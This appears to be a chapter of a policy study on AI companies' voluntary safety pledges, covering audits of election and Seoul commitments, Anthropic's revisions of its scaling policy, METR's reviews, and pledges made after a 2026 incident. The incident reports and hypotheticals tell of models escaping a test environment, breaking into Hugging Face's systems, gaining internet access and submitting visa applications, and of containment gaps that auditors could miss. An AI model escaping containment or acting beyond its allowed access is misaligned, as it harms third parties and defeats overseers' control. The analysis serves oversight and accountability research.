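The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined three rounds of responses from the companies about their progress. In May 2024, Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate Intelligence Committee, asked them for details, and 85 per cent provided some. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website in September. In December, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, made its own request, and 12 of the 27 companies replied. Only six responded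 all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

Companies may have answered the senator more readily because he could hold hearings or propose laws, but he also asked before the American election, when the subject was more urgent. The Brennan Center asked after the election and over the Christmas holidays. Emails published by the Brennan Center (2025) show that it wrote to Amazon on 18 December and wanted a statement before 16 January.

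The replies were often incomplete. On average, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments, even though one of them was openness with the public. The Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not reported, and used "not applicable" where a pledge did not fit a company's business, such as content rules for the chip designer ARM. It gave each company its best rating from the three occasions and accepted the company's claims as true.

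Many commitments were still rated as only partly met because the companies gave so little detail. Google reported contributing €25 million to a fund for fact-checkers. The social media platform X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. That doesn't show that the accord worked, because nobody knows how much deceptive content there would have been without it. Signing it also didn't settle what companies would do in later elections. In an open letter published by Verified Voting (2026), an American group concerned with election technology, campaigners were still asking companies to commit to the accord for future elections.

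### Company practice by mid-2026

The most recent broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, so the index describes the industry shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion.

The index has 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. The table shows each company's overall grade, its grade for safety frameworks, and what it did about the Seoul commitments.

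| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D− | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | Yes | No |

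Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework about 16 months after the deadline. Z.ai got the same two grades as Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed, and Mistral got the same two grades as DeepSeek. Mistral had also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI but came last overall, while Meta, which declined to sign that code, came fourth. A signature alone is therefore a poor guide to a company's practice.

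Some companies published frameworks but had not fully put them into effect. Two years after Seoul, the index listed implementation as "in progress" at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and as substantially complete at Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's entry relied on the company's own answer to a survey. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development. Axios covered this under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

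Four of the eight companies graded in the previous edition, from December 2025, received lower grades in this one, and only Meta received a higher grade. Some of the change may be because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. Some of the evidence on military use is disputed. Alibaba and Z.ai, for example, deny American allegations that they have ties to the Chinese military.

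The index also measures more than whether companies keep their promises. A company that kept every promise could still lose marks for not answering the institute's survey or not endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relied mainly on public information and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Largely the same companies do best in both studies, but this may partly be because those companies publish the most.

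### Which promises companies kept

Companies were most likely to fulfil a White House commitment when it also served their business. All 16 companies published descriptions of what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway. None had a lasting programme to help citizens understand the technology and its limits. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority.

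It also seems to have helped when a promise named another organization and gave it a specific task. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, and both did so through formal agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. But such an agreement may cover only part of the original promise. In its 2026 survey response, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

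The audits give only weak evidence that precise wording made companies keep their promises. The Seoul deadline was very precise, yet at least six of the 20 companies missed it. Nearly all the leading American developers met it, but they also had the largest safety teams and received the most public attention. No audit could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of differences among the companies that signed.

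It is even harder to tell whether the pledges changed anything. Wang and colleagues sometimes gave points for work that began before the White House commitments existed. Salesforce earned its point on protecting children for a task force announced in 2019, and Meta earned one on education for a programme it had described in 2022. These companies were doing what the pledge asked, but it cannot have caused them to start.

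Some of the most important promises concern what companies do in private. The Future of Life Institute could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also found that almost no company had arranged a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Developers sometimes paid the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI acknowledged that external testing had finished only after broad use inside the company.

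Whether companies share warnings about dangerous models is just as difficult to check. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in 2025 to tell one another about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026, the Forum announced that its members had done so, but did not disclose which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident they had reported. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the warnings were urgent or routine, or whether any member kept a serious problem to itself.

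## How AI companies revised their own safety frameworks

A company can rewrite its own safety framework without anyone else's agreement, so these frameworks show what happens to an early promise when the company changes its mind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has an unusually full public record of changes. The company has published nine versions since September 2023. In February 2026, it dropped its promise that, regardless of what its rivals did, it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

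### The parts of a framework

A safety framework usually combines a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and a fallback rule. The threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice to produce a biological weapon. The company tests whether a model has that ability. If it does, the company needs a particular safeguard. The fallback rule sets out what the company will do if the safeguard isn't ready, such as stopping training or delaying a release. Without a fallback rule, a company could discover a danger, fail to protect against it and carry on without breaking its commitment.

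The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic worries that such a model could make all the other dangerous abilities arrive very quickly. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation.

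Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain overall. To double that speed, it would need an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain, although twice the usual amount, would be only about 1.3 times the normal speed.

Anthropic adds several conditions. The new speed must be double both what the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further. No single test can establish all this, so the company has to judge from many kinds of evidence.

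The policy has two lists of safeguards for this threshold. The first contains Anthropic's own plans, which include logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for threats, and running ambitious security projects. The second, which is much more demanding, contains recommendations for the whole industry. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even state-backed attackers could not steal its models to cause a catastrophe, that no malicious insider, including the chief executive, could do so, and that the models themselves do not have dangerous goals. Anthropic promises to carry out its own plans, but writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

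### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

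The promise had an exception. In the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. The table shows the main changes since 2023, based on the policy's changelog.

| Revision | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Less frequent full testing; a model's ability to copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
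| March 2025 | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for help with state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
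| July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff need see the full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report |

Most of the looser terms concern what Anthropic must do before it builds or releases a model, while most of the stricter ones since February 2026 concern what it must disclose. Outsiders can now learn more about the company's risks than they could in 2023, but the policy gives them less assurance that the company will stop if the risks are high.

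The timing of some changes invites suspicion. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to protect against, and later that month it applied the standard to a model for the first time. It argued that the dangers the standard addressed did not warrant protection against such people. That may be right, but a company is likely to struggle to persuade outsiders that a requirement was unnecessary if it dropped the requirement just before having to meet it.

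### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers. If one paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy, so it withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping and breaking it.

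Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulatory input. Anthropic (2026) said in its February announcement that the new policy came from more than two years' experience with the old one's benefits and shortcomings.

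Critics blame Anthropic for helping to drive the race it cites as its reason. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in which leading figures condemned the company for a "reckless race" towards self-improving AI. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also criticised Anthropic.

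Whether Anthropic was right to drop the promise depends mainly on what a pause by one company would achieve. If rivals would take Anthropic's place, pausing would do the company great harm and make nobody safer. But a pause by a leading developer might persuade legislators to act or give rivals a reason to slow down, and nobody has tried it long enough to find out. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI.

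Anthropic already had well-funded rivals when it made the promise in 2023. If having such rivals is enough to justify withdrawing the promise, it was worth less than it appeared.

### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic replaced the general pause with promises that depend on its competitors. These promises cover "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research.

| Rivals' position | Anthropic's promise |
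|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed those safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
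| A rival is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The policy doesn't explicitly describe the last case, but none of its promises covers it. This case is also the most likely one when secretive companies are in a close race. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had clauses about rivals in their frameworks before Anthropic revised its own. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer. The February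 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was less specific. It said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones, but did not set out a procedure for deciding.

These clauses differ on what happens when a company cannot tell how well a rival protects its models. OpenAI's own safeguards would stay in force, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay. OpenAI's clause was the stronger promise on this point, although Anthropic's policy lists measures that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do.

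Even OpenAI's version could allow standards to fall a long way. Suppose three developers all have safeguards rated 10 on some scale, and one cuts its rating to 4. A second company could cut its own to 5 and still be more protective than the first. If the first then fell to 2, the second could drop to 3. The requirement to consider overall risk might stop this, but the company that wants to relax its safeguards would assess that risk itself.

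### What METR found

Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and has let METR, a non-profit evaluator, review parts of them. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

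METR reviewed two parts of the next report, published in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the risk that a model might pursue goals its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

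That review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed it, but redacted nothing. METR had much better access for its study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

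METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. One estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so these figures do not establish whether the company had reached it.

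The public August report had been more reassuring. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to the threshold.

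METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

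Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the information, which includes forecasts for future models, because it could help other developers move faster. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies including Anthropic. METR now sees more than it did in the pilot, but the public has to take more of its conclusions on trust.

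METR could at least report its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that since October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Rost judges accountability by whether an overseer can observe conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences. METR can observe much of Anthropic's conduct and, to some extent, demand justifications, but it can penalise the company only by damaging its reputation.

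Anthropic also promises that an outside party will review, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Like the Responsible Care audits of chemical companies, this review covers procedures, not outcomes.

### The threshold Anthropic met

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner traces the change through three versions of the company's prospectus, the last of which contained this announcement. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

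Counting expected progress makes the threshold a more useful warning, because benchmark results come after the research that produced them. It also makes the decision harder to check, and Anthropic did not identify the future models, say how much acceleration it expected, or publish the forecasts.

Before February 2026, reaching a threshold like this could have forced a pause. The March 2025 version set a threshold for dramatic acceleration and required safeguards for it, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to its own list of plans if the threshold is met. Its conditional promises about rivals may also apply, but perhaps not until it has, or is about to have, a particular model that crosses the threshold. The company had said a day earlier that its newest released model probably did not cross it.

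Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models. Nothing in the policy seems to have required the pause. A company can show restraint without a binding promise, but outsiders then have little basis for predicting when it will do so again.

### When a voluntary text gains legal force

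GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws can turn a company's own promises into legal duties, but none simply makes an entire voluntary framework binding.

| Source of legal force | What it requires | Who enforces it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The company chooses most of the safeguards |
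| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, and prompt reports of serious incidents | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations | It leaves companies similar freedom over the content |
| EU code of practice | Signatories use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office, which can enforce the Act with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The code is voluntary, and the Act's reach over models used only inside a company is less clear |
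| US securities law | A prospectus must not mislead investors about anything important | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors who sue | A company can disclose a danger without reducing it |

SB 53 makes it riskier to break a framework than to weaken it. A developer that skips a test it promised to run may be breaking the law, but it can legally drop the test if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also small for these companies. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of revenue for any of them.

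Anthropic has also separated its voluntary policy from the documents it uses to comply with the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy says the company addresses additional or different legal requirements, such as the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks. California can penalise a company for breaking its compliance framework, but a promise made only in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable in the same way. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could cover some claims in the voluntary policy.

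The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they refuse to sign the code. This gives the EU more power over what companies do than a law that only holds them to their own promises would, but it depends on the AI Office having enough expertise to challenge a developer's judgement.

Securities law can make companies more candid about safety, even though its purpose is to protect investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue over materially false or misleading statements in the filing. Two days after the threshold announcement, Zinner found no separate notice of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The risk of lawsuits may have prompted the disclosure, but METR's findings had also just made the subject hard to avoid.

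### A weak promise or a policy that learns

Anthropic's revisions can support two different conclusions about early promises. The first is that the pause was easy to promise in 2023, when dangerous thresholds seemed distant, and that Anthropic withdrew it as they came closer, as the signalling argument predicts. Within nine months of dropping the pause, the company announced that it had met a threshold that might have triggered one.

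Nobody in 2023 knew enough to write rules that would still make sense three years later. Some of the original tests were poor, and keeping them would have taken effort away from better ones. Anthropic published each change and explained many of them, which is better than keeping a rule on paper and quietly ignoring it. It has also met at least one of the goals introduced by its new policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. In July, the Future of Life Institute still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine companies it assessed.

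The second explanation works well for the tests and the reporting rules, where experience could show what was useful. It works less well for the pause, because Anthropic changed its judgement about what competitors and governments would do, rather than trying a pause under the old policy and finding that it failed. Reconsidering that judgement was reasonable, but a company under commercial pressure would also want to do so. The pause was therefore a weak promise, even if Anthropic made it sincerely.

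Better evidence would come from comparing many revisions at several companies. If companies are revising their policies because they have learned something, the changes would follow new technical findings and sometimes make their work slower or more expensive, whereas if the promises are weak, companies would loosen their rules shortly before those rules delayed a model. Researchers could ask technical experts to judge each change without telling them which company made it or what it was about to release. Changes to Anthropic's public goals could also be judged by the company's own standard, since it says it will try not to weaken those goals simply because it cannot meet them.

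A change in Anthropic's circumstances would be even more revealing. The company says it cannot promise to pause alone because others might not follow. If a law or an industry body held every frontier developer to comparable safeguards, that reason would no longer apply, and Anthropic would have to restore the promise or give a different reason for not doing so.

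## AI commitments made after the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. By early December, OpenAI had tightened its internal rules, six companies had signed a joint pledge at the White House, and three of them were planning a standards body. Several of the companies had also helped draft a set of principles after a meeting with King Charles. Most of these promises are too recent for anyone to have clearly kept or broken them.

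### From August to December

The first talks with government took place in private on 4 August, when the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss how the government might review frontier models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Unpublished rules may influence the companies that have read them, but nobody else can check whether those companies comply.

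On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios reported that the company would also rewrite its safety rules. In a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company continually tests the containment with its strongest models. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which use evidence to argue that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

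Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also begun discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and audits, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The three companies first wanted the government to take part. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Hadas Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. 李 reports that a draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

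The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but 李 reports that some members of the working group doubted the Center had the resources to keep up.

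According to 金融界, the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, the non-profit that reviews Anthropic's risk reports. The organisers had not yet contacted everyone on their list. They hoped to launch the Authority by early 2027 and appear not to have done so by early December.

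The White House pledge progressed faster, at least formally. Six chief executives and other leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump on 29 September. In October, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

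The Joint Commitment originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the first ones, the earliest of which is 31 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the agreement as a "nonbinding accord", and it remained nonbinding after the deadlines were added.

The Dumfries House Principles appeared the next day. The Ditchley Foundation describes them as a way to "frame human values and limits". They include prudence at the frontier and human accountability, but are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said engineers now had to put them into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system, and being ready to intervene.

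### The four layers

The Joint Commitment calls for each company to set up four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the main terms.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
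2. **An internal checking team.** The team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company from earlier examples, has a rule that no model may reach the internet during a test. The internal control is software that blocks the connection. The checking team makes sure nobody has switched it off, the auditor inspects a sample of tests, and the board committee asks why one test ran without the block. If the team notices three-quarters of such lapses and the auditor notices half of the rest, one lapse in eight goes unnoticed.

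The extra layers help much less if the rule is poor. Suppose Larkfield blocks a model's internet access but overlooks that the model can reach other companies through a shared storage system. The team and the auditor may both correctly report that the block works as intended. Auditors of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had the same limitation because they certified management systems instead of emissions. To catch the gap, an AI auditor would have to judge whether the controls are good enough, and the Joint Commitment does not clearly require that.

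The pledge also does not clearly give the checking team authority to stop a test. It requires companies to "empower" the team, which could mean anything from letting it send reports to letting it shut down a training run. OpenAI's system for halting jobs makes a shutdown technically possible, but its value depends on who can order one and whether a manager can overrule them.

### Compared with the 2023 pledge

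| | White House commitments, 2023 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | Eight promises, from specific tests to very broad aims, without deadlines | Four layers of control, described in general terms, with deadlines added in December |
| **Checking** | Outside experts help to test models, but no outsider has to check compliance | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a board committee receives its reports |
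| **Sanctions** | None | None announced |
| **Signatories** | Seven companies at first, and 16 by July 2024 | Six companies |

The main advance of the Joint Commitment is that an auditor working inside a company can examine its records and watch a test. Researchers who scored the 2023 commitments had to rely on what companies published about themselves. But the public may learn less than under the 2023 commitments, which required companies to publish reports on major new models. Under the Joint Commitment, the auditor's findings go to the board, and outsiders may hear only that an audit took place.

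The 2026 pledge also covers fewer subjects, leaving out the earlier promises on watermarks and on research into bias and privacy. A narrower pledge is easier to enforce, and the new one more directly addresses the danger that a developer's own model will break into someone else's systems.

Five of the six signatories had also signed in 2023. The exception is Elon Musk's xAI, which the December statement lists under SpaceX. Eleven of the 2023 signatories did not sign in December, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. It would be premature to read their absence as a bad sign, like the refusal to pledge after an incident in the earlier illustration of signalling, because the White House may not have asked all of them and some do not train frontier models. The second reason is less applicable to Amazon and Microsoft, since both have published frameworks for frontier safety.

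The Biden administration presented its commitments as interim measures until formal regulation arrived, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. The Joint Commitment's future is less clear. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving it legal force, but Duball describes the commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes. If companies think a law is unlikely, they have less reason to show that the voluntary version works.

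### How far the intrusion explains the new commitments

The evidence that the Hugging Face intrusion caused later commitments is strong for OpenAI's August changes, mixed for the Joint Commitment, and weak for the Dumfries House Principles. Many accounts treat the intrusion as the cause of everything that followed. Duball, for instance, writes that it "ignited the latest safety push".

The immediate cause of OpenAI's September pause was a research model gaining internet access. The separate July intrusion, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, had given the company an obvious reason to change its rules and may have made it quicker to pause. The ban on live internet access during training responds to both events.

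The idea for the standards body predates both disclosures, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one on 14 July. He might have heard about the break-in privately, but it had happened only a few days earlier, and a plan for a national institution usually takes longer to work out. The disclosures may still have helped the idea survive, since 李 reports that recent security incidents had made the matter more urgent. Political scientists would expect this, because a focusing event often helps people who already have a proposal ready.

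The draft executive order, which included government oversight, failed, and the companies fell back on a private body. If the intrusion had been enough by itself, the order might have survived too. The intrusion may have increased demand for action, while lobbying may have determined the form it took. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed the draft order, and both signed the Joint Commitment soon afterwards. They may have preferred its terms, but their choice also fits the theory that companies accept a modest voluntary standard to avoid a stricter one.

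The threat of a federal law was real but not very strong. Congress had been considering AI legislation, but in September Duball described it as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report. By early December, members had put forward three major proposals, each of which would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None had become law. Both the incident and these bills put pressure on companies, but the incident may also have increased support for the bills, so their effects are hard to separate.

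The wording of the Joint Commitment is better evidence of the intrusion's influence, because the promise that models will not hack or gain unintended access to other systems closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. The closest equivalent in the 2023 commitments was a promise to test for dangerous abilities, including whether a model could copy itself. This change fits the prediction from the signalling argument.

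There were other incidents besides the Hugging Face intrusion. SiliconANGLE attributed the August talks to several incidents in which models seemed to have gone rogue. The task force's first action in October followed an incident at Anthropic in which a model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Ashley Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). Without the Hugging Face intrusion, another incident might have prompted a similar pledge a few months later.

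The Dumfries House Principles are only loosely connected to the intrusion. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) links them to growing concern about whether people can keep control of powerful AI. The intrusion probably contributed to that concern, but the principles also cover work, education and the environment, which are unrelated to a model escaping from a test.

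By contrast, Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision to delay training. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

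The delay counts as a post-incident commitment, but Amodei's explanation was about the future. If his account is correct, it would be a mistake to label the delay a response to the intrusion just because it came after 16 July. His account may be incomplete, though. Anthropic had recently had its own incident with the visa applications, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had just told investors that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Any of these could also have affected the decision.

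### Reasons to believe the companies

Companies have already given up development time for their promises. OpenAI lost 11 days of training and evaluation on its most capable models, and Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of pretraining. These losses are better evidence of sincerity than a signature, although a company might also pause because it needs time to fix expensive technical problems.

Anthropic's delay is a large sacrifice for the company, but it may have only a small effect on the world. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors can continue all of theirs. If the estimate is right, the delay gives society little extra time, though it is still evidence of Anthropic's intentions.

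The Joint Commitment has support from people who usually distrust regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. A voluntary standard can start within months. The December deadlines also suggest that the companies were willing to make a general text more specific, whereas the 2023 commitments had no comparable follow-up.

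Trump argued that the companies would enforce the agreement because their survival depended on it, and predicted that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). His argument has some merit. After Bhopal, investors marked down chemical companies that had nothing to do with the accident. AI developers may fear the same, in which case each would want the others to be careful.

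Even if AI companies want their rivals to be careful, nothing in the four layers lets Google inspect OpenAI or lets either company penalise the other. AI companies would need something like the nuclear industry's peer inspections and shared accident costs before they could police each other more than loosely. The Standards Authority might provide this if its members agree to inspections and penalties.

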